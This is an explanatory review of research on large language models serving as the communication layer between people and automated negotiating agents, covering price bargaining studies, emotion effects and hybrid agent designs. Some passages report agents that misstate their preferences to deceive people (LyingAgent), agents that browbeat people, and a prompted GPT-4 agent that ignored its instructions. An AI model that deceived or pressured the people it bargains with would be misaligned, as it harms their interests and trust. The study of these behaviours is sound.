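# Large Language Models as the Communication Layer in Negotiation between People and Automated Agents

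## What is human-agent negotiation, and what do words do in it?

Human-agent negotiation is bargaining between a person and a computer program. The two sides want different things, either can refuse, and they trade proposals until they agree or run out of time. Researchers build such programs, known as automated negotiating agents, to teach people to bargain, to stand in for a human opponent in experiments, and to settle an appointment or a price on someone's behalf.

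For a long time, these agents could rank thousands of possible deals in a moment, but the people negotiating with them had to respond by clicking on a menu. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose, offer a way around this. A designer can place an LLM between the person and the strategy engine, the program that decides the offers. The LLM then serves as the communication layer, turning the person's messages into data and the engine's decisions into sentences. Whether this layer is worth having depends on what words do in bargaining, and most of the evidence on that comes from people bargaining with other people.

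### Prices and trades

The simplest negotiation is over one price. In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people haggled over a house listed at $240,000. The researchers privately told the buyer that the house was worth $235,000 to them, and told the seller that it was worth $225,000. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price a party would accept before walking away. The prices between the two form the zone of possible agreement, where both parties are better off than with no sale. The $10,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal, and the sale price determines how the parties split it. At $228,000, the buyer gains $7,000 and the seller $3,000. If the house had been worth only $220,000 to the buyer, there would be no zone of possible agreement, and both would do better to walk away.

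With one price, whatever one side gains the other loses. This changes when there are several things to settle. Mell and Gratch (2017), in *Grumpy & Pinocchio*, used a game in which a person and an agent divide four kinds of goods, five units of each, and score points for every unit they get:

| One unit of | Points to the person | Points to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spices | 4 | 1 |
| Bananas | 3 | 2 |
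| Gold | 2 | 3 |
| Iron | 1 | 4 |

If they could split everything evenly, each side would score 25. If instead the person takes all the spices and bananas and the agent takes all the gold and iron, each scores 35. The opposite division gives each side 15. The joint total therefore ranges from 30 to 70, and both sides gain when each gives up what it values less. But each side sees only its own column, so a person who assumes that the agent wants the same goods will think no deal could be better for both than an even split.

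Each player also had a fallback of 4 points if ten minutes passed without a deal. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. It sets the reservation price, since nobody should accept a deal worth 3 points when they would get 4 without one.

Negotiations usually proceed by alternating offers, in which one side proposes and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer or leaves. *Genius* (Lin, Kraus and colleagues, 2012) describes a platform that works this way. If the deadline passes, a preset status quo outcome takes effect, and either party can opt out earlier. Each party's scores are private, so a good agent needs an opponent model, a running estimate of what the other party values most.

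Mell and Gratch's agents show how simple such a model can be. There are 24 ways to rank four goods by preference, and the agent starts with all of them. If the person says they like spices best, 6 orders remain. If they add that they like bananas more than gold, 3 remain. The agent assumes whichever remaining order would earn it the most points, and keeps that guess until the person corrects it. When two statements contradict each other, the agent looks for an earlier statement to discard, starting with the oldest, and tells the person which one it dropped. It then uses its guess to propose swaps, such as giving the person one more unit of their favourite good in return for one unit of the agent's favourite.

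### Menus, set phrases and emoticons

Lin and colleagues built Genius mainly so that researchers could design agents and test them against each other, but it also has a window where a person can send offers, review earlier ones and check each against their own score sheet. One of its test scenarios is a hiring negotiation over five terms, with 1,296 possible contracts. The applicant cannot write that one term matters more than the rest, so the agent has to work this out from the offers. In their paper on *NegoChat*, an early chat-based agent, Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues (2014) complained that existing agents forced people to use menus "or other non-natural interfaces".

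IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), a browser-based platform that Mell and Gratch introduced to a wider public in 2017, allows a limited form of conversation. A person can send emoticons, choose from set phrases such as "Why don't you make an offer?", and state or ask about preferences using five relations (more than, less than, equal, best, least). Designers can write any lines for the agent, but the person cannot write their own. Offers can be partial, for example dividing the bananas but leaving the gold undecided. The agent's portrait changes expression, and a flashing ellipsis shows when it is preparing an offer.

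Even so, the wording mattered. Mell and Gratch paired 196 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with one of four versions of an agent that introduced itself as an artificial intelligence named Brad. All four made and accepted offers by the same rules but differed in tone and in how freely they revealed their preferences. The nice versions turned down an offer with "I'm sorry, but I don't think that offer is fair to me" and showed sadness, while the nasty ones replied "That's not fair" and showed anger. The nasty versions outscored their human opponents by more than the nice versions did, a small to moderate difference (about 0.4 standard deviations).

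Withholding preferences did more harm and lowered the scores of both the person and the agent. Versions of the agent that revealed a preference only in return for one drew more messages from people, but more of those negotiations ran out of time, which left the two sides with a combined 8 points.

Other researchers soon tried their own ideas on the same platform. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest in which programs had previously bargained only with each other, added a Human-Agent League. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports that five entries and a baseline agent each faced 25 people, and that each person negotiated once, for ten minutes.

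The highest-scoring agent, LyingAgent, beat the baseline by 9.6 points on average. Its messages led people to believe it wanted the same goods they did, so it looked generous when it gave up goods that were nearly worthless to it. People tended to think they had a fair deal, though the split was closer to 70/30. Agent Cena came second, 6.9 points above the baseline. It opened by demanding 90% of the total value and sent angry, aggressive messages.

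Two other agents, Wotan and Elphaba, won the prize for likeability, which was measured by three questions after the negotiation. Neither was liked more than the baseline, a good-natured program that asked about preferences and then made fair partial offers. Ratings rose with the number of messages Wotan sent but fell with the number Cena sent, so talking more did not help by itself. The sample was small, with twenty-five people per agent, and nobody had to negotiate again with an agent that had browbeaten them. Mell and colleagues suspected that the scores of Cena and LyingAgent might collapse in repeated negotiations.

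### What words add to an offer

People can convey their priorities much faster in words than through offers. In the league, people made few offers, so the agents often had to rely on what people stated about their preferences. Most entries made poor use of these statements. Receiving more of them was not associated with a higher score on its own for any entry, though LyingAgent did benefit from them when it also made many offers. Better communication helps an agent only if its strategy engine acts on the information it receives.

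Words can also give reasons, and two reasons for the same price can have different effects. Heddaya and colleagues cite a study by Alice Lee and Daniel Ames, who compared a buyer's "I can't pay more" with "it's not worth more". The first did more to shape the seller's view of what the buyer was willing to pay. That makes sense, because it is a statement about the buyer's limit, while the second is an opinion about the goods that the seller can dispute.

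The best-known evidence on firmness concerns anger. In an experiment reported in *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004), 128 students in Amsterdam played the seller of a batch of mobile phones and negotiated price, warranty and service contract by computer. They believed the buyer was another student, but it was a script that made the same offers to everyone. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the seller saw a note announcing the offer the buyer intended to make next. In one group the note added "this offer makes me really angry", in another it added "I am happy with this offer", and in the third it expressed no feeling.

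Between the first round and the sixth, sellers lowered their demands by 210 points when they faced an angry buyer, 173 when the buyer was neutral, and 122 when the buyer was happy. Van Kleef argues that this happens because people treat emotion as a clue to the other side's limit. An angry buyer seems close to walking away, while a happy one seems to have room to give more. Sellers with angry buyers became angrier themselves and still conceded more, so mood alone does not explain the result. They also formed the worst impression of their buyer, rating it 1.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.55 for the happy buyer.

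*A successful direct replication*, an independent repeat of the study, found almost the same pattern, so the effect seems real under those conditions. It may not fully carry over to ordinary bargaining. The students thought they were reading private feelings that the buyer did not know they could see, whereas anger in an open message could be a bluff. The students also had no option to leave.

*Infuriating Impasses* (Yip and Schweinsberg, 2017) added the option to walk out. In its first study, 302 people recruited online played a landlord negotiating with a scripted counterpart that they believed was a person. After an angry reply to their opening offer, 11% walked out, compared with 3% after a neutral one. Among 187 students playing a recruiter, the figures were 14% and 2%. Anger therefore led to roughly one extra lost deal for every eight to twelve angry replies, which could easily wipe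 out the gains from the people who stayed. It did less damage late in the talks than at the start.

The effect also varies with the people and the setting. In *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, anger drew larger concessions from European American negotiators and smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators. In a study of 87 participants, Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) found that the effect depends on whether the emotion targets the person or their behaviour. In *Tactical anger in negotiation* (Jang and Bottom, 2022), two people negotiated live instead of one of them receiving scripted messages. Expressed anger generally reduced trust and made the parties worse at carrying out the deal.

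An earlier study found that people offer less to an angry partner than to a happy one when they have little to lose if the offer is rejected. *Many Labs 5* repeated the study and found an effect one ninth as large. Anger probably wins concessions in short, one-off exchanges that neither side can leave, but it seems risky elsewhere.

Finally, words can build rapport, which seems to improve goodwill more than price. The happy buyer in Amsterdam made the best impression but got the smallest concessions. Mell and Gratch's nicest and most open agent was the only one of the four that did worse on average than its human opponents.

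### Talking against offers only

All of these studies vary one feature of the messages. Heddaya and colleagues instead removed language altogether from one round of their house negotiation. They recruited participants through university behavioural labs and paid bonuses that depended on the price. Each person bargained twice in the same role, with a different partner each time. In one round, they used an online chat that accepted only numbers. In the other, they spoke on a Zoom call with the cameras off and could say anything except their private value or how the bonus worked. About half the sessions began with the numbers and half with the call. The study therefore tested spoken rather than typed language, and all the participants were human.

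| | Numbers only | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Ended in agreement | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average agreed price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of price | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| Average duration | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Repeated offers per negotiation | 11.3 | 1.6 |

Speech led to more deals than numbers did. Each pair had $10,000 to share only if they reached a deal, so the average surplus per pair rose from about $9,000 with numbers to about $9,700 with speech. Speech favored neither buyers nor sellers as a group, since the average price stayed almost exactly halfway between the two private values.

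The spread of prices may be the more striking result. In a zone only $10,000 wide, the standard deviation cannot exceed $5,000, so some of the numbers-only deals must have closed outside it. In those deals, either the buyer paid more than the house was worth to them or the seller accepted less than it was worth to them. Without words, people also kept repeating the same offer, which showed the other side only that they had not moved.

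The buyers and sellers negotiated only a price, so they had nothing to trade off, and the experiment cannot show whether talk helps people find deals like the one with the spices and the iron. The stakes were also only a few dollars. Heddaya and colleagues looked at which kinds of talk were associated with better prices and found, for example, that sellers who asked questions early on tended to get better prices. They treat this analysis as exploratory because it shows only correlation.

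A much larger study examined typed messages between people. Until May 23, 2016, buyers and sellers haggling on eBay's German site could exchange only numbers. eBay then let desktop users attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer, but did not change the mobile app. *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2023) compares desktop users with app users across 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks before and after the change.

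The share of desktop negotiations that ended in a sale rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to mobile. The increase was small, but only about 6% of the negotiations that could include a message had one. If the whole effect came from those, a message raised the chance of a sale by 7.7 points, from a base of 44%, and cut the rate of breakdown by 14%. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 points, because it scales up a small difference. The result is still notable because many economic models predict that non-binding talk between self-interested bargainers does nothing or makes things worse, and because these were real sales, with an average asking price of about $100.

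The gain grew for four weeks and then levelled off. Over the same period, repeat sellers' messages became more alike, and messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to end in a sale. Backus and colleagues think the sellers were learning what to write. Their reading of the texts is only descriptive, but it fits earlier findings that cost-based reasons work well and that gushing can backfire. So a text box alone may not help people much if they do not know how to use it.

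In all of this, a person had to understand the words and choose the reply. The agents of 2017 had prewritten lines, and the people facing them clicked on phrases from a list. With an LLM in between, a person can type anything to an agent, and the agent can reply in free text. Do people and agents negotiate better when the agent can converse?

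## How does a language model translate between a person and a negotiating program?

In *Toward a Better Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of Negotiation*, Lin, Hale and Gratch (2023) describe an agent that uses an LLM as its communication layer, with enough detail to work through one of its turns by hand. They kept the decision rules of IAGO, the menu-based platform, and replaced the menus with a chat box.

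The agent bargains over three crates of records, two lamps and one painting. The task comes from an earlier study in which pairs of people divided the items face to face. Each item earned its owner tickets for a $100 lottery. Records earned one player the most tickets and lamps earned the other the most, so both could gain from a trade.

### From a message to a decision

When a message arrives, GPT-4 first labels it with one or more of seven dialogue acts. A dialogue act is the function a message serves in the negotiation, whatever its wording.

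| Dialogue act | A message of this kind |
|---|---|
| Making an offer | "You have the painting and I'll have a lamp" |
| Asking for an offer | "What would you suggest?" |
| Accepting | "Works for me" |
| Rejecting | "No, that's too little" |
| Asking about preferences | "Which of these do you like best?" |
| Stating a preference | "I'm not really into art" |
| None of these | "Cold in here, isn't it?" |

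The prompt contains three worked examples and an instruction to look for clues in the message and reason from them before choosing a label. The label determines what the agent does next. If the person asks for an offer, the agent makes one. If they ask about its preferences, it answers, and if they volunteer a preference, it shares one of its own.

Suppose a person writes that they love the lamps and don't want the painting. A second model, GPT-3.5, marks each kind of item as liked, disliked or not mentioned, in a fixed format that a program can read. The program keeps a running score for each item, equal to the number of positive statements minus the number of negative ones. The lamps now score +1, the painting −1, and the records, which the person didn't mention, 0.

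The program uses the scores only to rank the items. It converts the ranks into weights with the formula 2j/(k(k+1)), where k is the number of kinds of item and j is an item's rank, counting up from 1 for the least important. With three kinds of item, k(k+1) is 12, so the painting gets 2/12, or 0.17, the records get 4/12, or 0.33, and the lamps get 6/12, or 0.50. The weights always add up to one, but they are crude, since a person who mentions the lamps once and a person who praises them five times both end up with 0.50.

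The person then offers to keep both lamps and one crate of records, leaving the agent the other two crates and the painting. To score the offer for one side, the program multiplies that side's weight for each item by the share of the item it would receive, then adds the results. Suppose the agent's weights are 0.50 for records, 0.33 for the painting and 0.17 for lamps.

| | Records | Lamps | Painting | Total |
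|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's weight | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | |
| Agent receives | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | |
| Agent's score | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | **0.67** |
| Person's estimated weight | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | |
| Person receives | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | |
| Person's estimated score | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0 | **0.61** |

Before accepting an offer, the agent checks four things. The offer must leave the agent better off than before. The person's gain may exceed the agent's by no more than a margin the experimenter sets. The same margin applies to the whole deal, because the two sides can settle it in pieces and small concessions could add up to a lopsided total. Finally, the deal must beat the agent's fallback, its BATNA. The offer above passes the fairness checks with any margin because the agent comes out slightly ahead. If the person had asked for two crates as well as the lamps, the agent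 would have scored 0.50 and the person 0.72, and the agent would have accepted only with a margin of at least 0.22.

When the agent rejects an offer, it makes a counteroffer from the items still unsettled. It proposes that the person get one unit of their favourite item, here a lamp, and that it get one unit of its own favourite, here a crate. If both want the same item and only one unit is left, the agent gives it up. Followed literally, this rule is very generous. After two such swaps the person has both lamps, the agent has two crates, and one crate and the painting remain. Both sides now rank the last crate highest, so the agent yields it, and then yields the painting for the same reason. The person ends with 0.78 and the agent with 0.33, which is worse for the agent than the offer it rejected. The language model plays no part in this, so better wording would not fix it.

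### From a decision to a message

The agent also has an emotional state, a number from 1 (very angry) to 7 (very happy). A fair offer from the person, or an acceptance, moves it up by one. An unfair offer or a rejection moves it down by one. GPT-3.5 also classifies the tone of the person's last message as angry, happy or neither, and the state moves down by one for angry or up by one for happy. The effects can cancel out, as when a person accepts an offer angrily. In tests, Lin, Hale and Gratch started the agent at 3, "somewhat angry", because they wanted to provoke emotional reactions. A fair offer would bring it to neutral, and a fair offer in a cheerful message would bring it to somewhat happy.

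The program then picks a template. When the agent is about to accept an offer, the template lists what each side would receive in total and includes a question about whether that is correct. GPT-4 rewords the filled-in template to suit the current emotion, the program adds a matching emoji, and the person sees only the final version.

The LLM never chooses an offer, but it can distort one while rewording it, for instance by changing a number or turning a question into a statement. Lin, Hale and Gratch tested how well their agent reads messages but did not measure how faithfully it words the engine's decisions. A designer could check for such errors by running the reading step on the agent's own sentence before sending it and comparing the result with the engine's decision.

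There is better evidence that the model's sentences would sound right. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had five experts rate replies that people and models wrote at the same points in negotiations between people. On coherence, GPT-4 scored 4.47 out of 5 in one scenario and 4.05 in another, against 4.50 and 4.14 for the human replies. On strategic value, it scored 4.04 and 3.24, against 4.39 and 3.38. GPT-4 chose the content of its replies as well as the wording, and it came closer to people on coherence than on strategic value, which is a reason to leave strategy to the negotiating program.

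### How much the 2023 agent understood

Lin, Hale and Gratch tested each reading step separately. They used a public collection of everyday conversations for emotion and transcripts of the face-to-face negotiations between people for the other steps.

| What the model had to read | Test material | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue acts | 350 statements, 50 of each kind | GPT-4 | F1 0.75 |
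| Emotion | 150 lines, a third each angry, happy and other | GPT-3.5 | F1 0.76 |
| Preferences | 426 statements | GPT-3.5 | 67% correct |
| Offers | 377 statements | GPT-4 | 31% correct |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often a label is right when the model uses it and how often the model uses it on messages that should have it. A preference counted as correct only if the model marked all three items correctly, and an offer only if the model got the number of each item right for both sides.

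GPT-4's accuracy on offers was very low, partly because the transcripts recorded what the negotiators said but not what they pointed at. They had blocks on the table to stand for the items, so a reader who cannot see the blocks cannot tell what "I was gonna offer you these three" refers to. GPT-4 sometimes replied that it did not have enough information. Excluding those cases raises its accuracy only to 34%, so most of its errors were wrong answers given without warning. The test did not separate offers that were clear from the words alone from those that were not, so GPT-4 may have misread some clear ones too.

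The agent's main safeguard is to repeat every offer back to the person before accepting or rejecting it. If it has misread "I'll take one crate" as "I'll take all the crates", the person can see the mistake in the summary and correct it, so the error leads to an extra message instead of a bad deal. This works only if the person reads the summary, and a summary of three kinds of item is easier to check than one of twelve contract terms.

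Preferences have no such safeguard. If GPT-3.5 had caught the remark about the painting but missed the one about the lamps, lamps and records would have tied at zero. If the tie went to the records, the agent would treat the person as a rival for the crates and offer one crate to each side. The person would probably think the agent had ignored them. Later statements can correct the count, but the agent never asks whether it has understood what the person wants.

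### The same model without the engine

For comparison, Lin, Hale and Gratch also built an agent that was just GPT-4 with a long prompt. The prompt described the task, what each item was worth to the agent, and roughly the same rules the hybrid version followed. The model also wrote private thoughts before each message.

This agent broke the rules in several ways. It proposed that each side take two crates of records, though there were only three. It ignored a question about its preferences, although its instructions told it to answer. It also added a pouting emoji to a polite opening line. The hybrid agent cannot propose dividing more crates than there are, because its program only considers possible divisions of the items.

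The comparison was informal. The researchers negotiated with both agents themselves and read the transcripts, leaving a pilot with users for later. The published excerpts do not all favour the hybrid. After one remark about lamps, the prompted GPT-4 offered the split worked out above, with two crates and the painting for itself, and the person accepted happily. When asked about its tastes, the hybrid said that it liked the lamps far more than the painting but did not mention the records, and the person suggested splitting the lamps. The test therefore supports the claim that the engine gives a designer more control, but it gives no evidence that the hybrid gets better deals.

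### What newer models can read

The models in these tests date from June 2023. Today's models may read better, but how much better depends on what the agent has to read.

Explicit prices and quantities are now the easy part of the translation. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a mid-sized open model extracted ticket prices, departure times and opening hours from text with 95 to 99% accuracy, depending on the kind of fact. However, that text was written by language models, which write more tidily than people do.

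Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had people negotiate a lease by typing to an AI landlord. One copy of GPT-4 played the landlord, and a second copy read the conversation and recorded what each side had proposed. In a pilot with six people, two coders checked all of the second copy's readings and found them correct. The model was probably a later version of the GPT-4 that scored only 31% on the antiques, but the bigger difference seems to be the task. Each term of the lease had seven listed options, such as "Internet + Water" or "All utilities" for the utilities, and the tenant could see the list on the screen. After the pilot, the designers also let people paste an option's description straight into the chat. Giving people clear names for offers can do a lot to help a model understand them.

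Matching keywords is a poor substitute for having a language model interpret the messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 negotiations between language models, of which a keyword program counted 27 as agreements. Someone then read the other three and found that two were also agreements. In one, the closing message stated the agreed split but left out the word ACCEPT, and in the other the word was on the wrong line.

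Working out what two people finally agreed to after a long conversation is harder. In 2024 tests by Kwon and colleagues, which used transcripts of negotiations between people, GPT-4 answered an average of 65% of questions about the final agreement correctly. An expert could get nearly all of them right. Asking the model to work step by step brought its accuracy close to 100% on the questions that needed arithmetic, such as how many points a player had earned.

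**Dialogue acts.** Results vary a lot, mostly because researchers use different sets of labels. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.62 on dialogue acts and persuasion strategies together in the same 2024 tests. GPT-4.1 identified negotiators' strategies in written disputes with 81% accuracy in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025). In *DigitalCoach* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached 0.85 on the dialogue acts of people coaching others through computer tasks. In *DeliChess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.54 on people solving chess puzzles together and matched the human annotators' labels 58% of the time. Neither 2026 test involved bargaining. Seven plain labels like those in the antiques task should be easier to apply than most of these schemes, but nobody seems to have rerun that test with a current model.

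Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a negotiator's highest or lowest priority 91% of the time on easier questions and 83% on harder ones. As it saw more of the conversation, it got better at inferring the partner's priorities but worse at recalling its own, which it had been given in the prompt at the start. In a hybrid agent, the program stores the agent's own priorities, so the agent does not lose them in a long conversation.

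Getting the whole order of priorities right partway through a negotiation is much harder. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) used conversations in which two people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. There are six possible orders, so a random guess is right 17% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters, working from a prompt alone, got the exact order 37% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on this kind of negotiation, got it 54% of the time.

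Unlike the 2023 agent, Cui and Lin's main system has the LLM rate how well the conversation fits each of the six orders, rather than choose one, and a formula turns the ratings into probabilities. On a measure where 0 is perfect and equal odds for all six orders would score 0.139, this system scored 0.085. When they instead asked the large model the same question five times and counted the answers as votes, it scored 0.194, worse than equal odds. It was too confident when it was wrong, and an engine that relies on a confident wrong estimate will make offers that miss what the person wants. The ratings also worked only when the LLM read the whole conversation each time. When it rated one message at a time, the estimates were worse than equal odds.

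*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses offers as well as remarks as evidence of a negotiator's priorities. GPT-4.1 reduces each remark to a target, such as an item or a comparison between two items, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". A formula then calculates how likely that remark would be under each possible set of priorities and multiplies the result by the likelihood of the offer that came with it.

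The antiques example shows how this differs from counting. In the formula, the chance that a person speaks in favor of an item equals the item's weight. Across the six possible orders, lamps have a weight of 0.50 in two, 0.33 in two and 0.17 in two. If all six start out equally likely, the probability that lamps come first is 33%. One remark in favor of lamps raises it to 50%, and a second raises it to 64%. The 2023 agent puts lamps first after a single remark and treats that as settled.

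In a simulated six-party negotiation over a sports facility, estimating scores from remarks and offers together gave an average squared error of 159, compared with 189 for offers alone and 163 for GPT-4.1's direct guesses. When every party used the combined method, all six agreed in 62% of negotiations, compared with 56% with offers alone and 32% with direct guesses. Language models played all six parties, so the results do not show how well the method works with people. The method also assumes that people tell the truth about what they want, which is risky in bargaining. LyingAgent, for example, won a competition by misstating its preferences.

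**Emotions.** The 0.76 score for emotion in the 2023 tests calls for some caution. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) asked four people to relabel a sample of messages from the same collection of everyday conversations. Their average agreement, with the original label counted as a fifth opinion, was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree that much, a model's score against one person's label depends partly on luck. Four newer open models, choosing among seven emotions, scored at best 0.56 for happiness, 0.48 for anger and 0.16 for fear. They made the most mistakes on messages with negations or exclamation marks, which annoyed negotiators use often, and got nearly half of those messages wrong.

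Disputes are a better test for a negotiating agent, and LLMs seem to recognize emotion in them better than older software does. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with an older model trained on tweets, using 2,025 written disputes between people playing the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The older model labeled "What if the shirt has been damaged?" as joy, while GPT-4o labeled it as fear. The anger GPT-4o detected also correlated more strongly with the frustration people reported afterwards (0.54 against 0.29). Giving GPT-4o the earlier messages and letting it answer "neutral" helped a little more.

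The newest comparison with human readers is less favorable. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 255 people rate the emotions in 50 messages from human sellers. GPT-4.1's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58 for anger, 0.44 for compassion and 0.32 for joy, but close to zero for sadness and fear. An agent can therefore detect anger more reliably than worry.

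An agent that detects anger must also decide how to respond to it. In the jersey disputes, arguments tended to end without a settlement when the seller answered the buyer's anger with more anger, and to end well when the seller stayed calm. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt the 2023 agent's rule of moving towards anger whenever the person does. The rule suits an experiment meant to provoke people, but it would be an odd choice for an agent that deals with a company's customers.

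### Choosing how to say it

The 2023 agent can vary its mood, but the mood doesn't change the content of a counteroffer. In *FishBargain*, Kong, Han and colleagues (2025) also let the program choose the kind of argument. Their agent haggles on Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace, for people selling second-hand goods who are often offline when a buyer writes.

The system has three parts. A price extractor reads the buyer's offers, including relative ones such as "How about a 20% discount?", and writes out the calculation. A planner, itself an LLM, considers what the buyer is likely to do next, then picks one of seven moves, such as proposing a price, countering, holding firm or closing the deal. If the move needs a price, a separate routine draws one at random from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price. Finally, a generator writes the message.

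In 2018, He and colleagues separated the choice of move from the wording, and OG-Narrator later used a formula to set the price and an LLM to put it into words. Kong and colleagues found that such agents repeat themselves whenever the same move comes up twice, so they used LLMs to summarise the techniques in real Xianyu chats into seven "language skills". Their agent can stress the product's quality, offer an extra such as free shipping, joke or complain, compare the item with others on the market, promise good after-sales service, warn that the item may sell out soon, or reply plainly. It picks one at random each time, so it could make the same counteroffer of 180 yuan with a joke in one message and a warning in the next.

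Kong and colleagues added the parts to a plain LLM, first separately and then together. GPT-4o judged whether each conversation ended in a sale and at what price. The last column shows how far the price was above the seller's lowest acceptable price, where 100% is the full asking price.

| Version | Ended in a sale | Price within the seller's range |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 55.3% | 4.8% |
| With price extractor | 68.2% | 14.9% |
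| With choice of move | 56.1% | 11.3% |
| With language skills | 59.6% | 9.6% |
| With anticipation of the buyer | 60.8% | 11.7% |
| All parts | 69.3% | 15.4% |

The price extractor, which identifies the buyer's price, accounts for almost all of the improvement in sales, more than the planning or phrasing. Even the full agent sold at prices much closer to the seller's lowest price than to the asking price. Thousands of sellers have tried FishBargain, but these figures come from the automatic test, and Kong and colleagues do not specify whether the buyers were people or a program.

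Three human judges also compared replies from 100 conversations. They preferred the full agent to the plain LLM every time. The full agent won 50% of comparisons and lost 44% against the version that had only the price extractor. Its arguments made its messages more persuasive to the judges, by 61% to 28%, but less natural, by 30% to 44%.

As a setting in an agent, "nuance" can mean a type of argument, as in FishBargain, or an emotion that rises or falls in response to the negotiation, as in the 2023 agent. With either setting, a designer can hold the price fixed and test the effect of changing only how the agent presents it. Mell and Gratch did this with prewritten lines, but an LLM can do it with messages that nobody wrote in advance.

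These settings raise the question of what a person should be able to learn from the agent's tone. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents against a simulated bargainer whose price is set by a formula. Separate settings for mood and toughness shape its messages but never change the price. In some versions the tone reflects how tough the bargainer is, and in others it reveals little. No people took part, but people would probably react to the difference, as Van Kleef's sellers did when they took anger as a clue to the buyer's limit. People will look for meaning in the tone even if the agent picks it at random, as FishBargain picks its arguments. They can learn something true from it if it depends on the engine's position, so that the agent sounds firm only when it has little room left.

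## Should the language model also decide the offers?

In the antiques agent and in FishBargain, ordinary code sets the numbers and the language model puts them into sentences. The alternative is an end-to-end LLM agent, in which one model reads the conversation, decides what to offer and writes the message. That design is simpler to build, and the model can respond to things the designer didn't anticipate. Researchers tried an early form of it first, and its problems led them to separate deciding the offer from writing the message.

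### Why researchers separated strategy from wording

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used transcripts of people dividing books, hats and balls to train neural networks to bargain by generating text one word at a time. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a program practises repeatedly and shifts towards whatever scores higher. This made the networks better at winning items, but their messages became ungrammatical.

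*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits the agent into three parts. A parser turns each message into a dialogue act, so "How about 150?" becomes "propose, 150". A manager picks the next act, such as "counter, 245", based on the acts so far. A generator then finds a sentence that a person wrote at a similar point in another negotiation and swaps in the new price. The sentences came from 6,682 typed negotiations between people over goods listed on Craigslist, an American classified ads site.

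A network that writes word by word chooses from a vocabulary of nearly 14,000 words, and reinforcement learning will change any of those choices if that raises the score, even if the English gets worse. The manager chooses from fewer than ten kinds of act, plus a price. Reinforcement learning can change only those choices, so the sentences are still ones that people wrote.

He et al. then hired people online to bargain with the agents or with each other. Afterwards, each person rated from 1 to 5 how reasonably human their partner had seemed. In the table, a price score of 1 means the agent got its target price, and 0 means it got the midpoint between the two sides' targets.

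| Partner | Human-likeness | Ended in a deal | Price score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 |
| Word by word, imitating people | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 |
| Split, imitating people | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 |
| Split, with a hand-written price rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Word by word, after practising for price | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Split, after practising for price | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 |

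After practising to get a better price, the word-by-word agent used three sentences for 82% of its messages. It nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. The split agent kept writing sensible English.

Separating language from strategy kept the language sound, but negotiations still failed. The agent trained to get a good price would not compromise and failed to reach a deal in 78% of its negotiations, more than the agent that could barely write. It had trained against a program that imitated people and usually gave in after a few refusals, so it did not learn a strategy that suited real people, who got annoyed and left. The agent that people found most human used a simple rule for its counteroffers, splitting the difference.

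### Setting the price with a formula

Large language models removed the original problem because they write fluently whatever price they choose, but they often chose bad prices. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) had models bargain over 930 products with real Amazon price histories. The seller's cost was the lowest price on record, and the buyer's budget was 80% of the highest. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, every model tested lost money overall as the buyer, although it was instructed never to exceed its budget. This was partly because of the first bid. GPT-4 opened at 90% of its budget on average, which left it almost nothing to gain.

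Their remedy, OG-Narrator, takes the price away from the model. In turn t of T, the buyer offers

(0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × budget

With a budget of $100 and ten turns, the buyer opens at $50 and goes up by $5 a turn. It accepts as soon as the seller asks for no more than the formula's price for that turn. The LLM writes the sentence that presents each offer.

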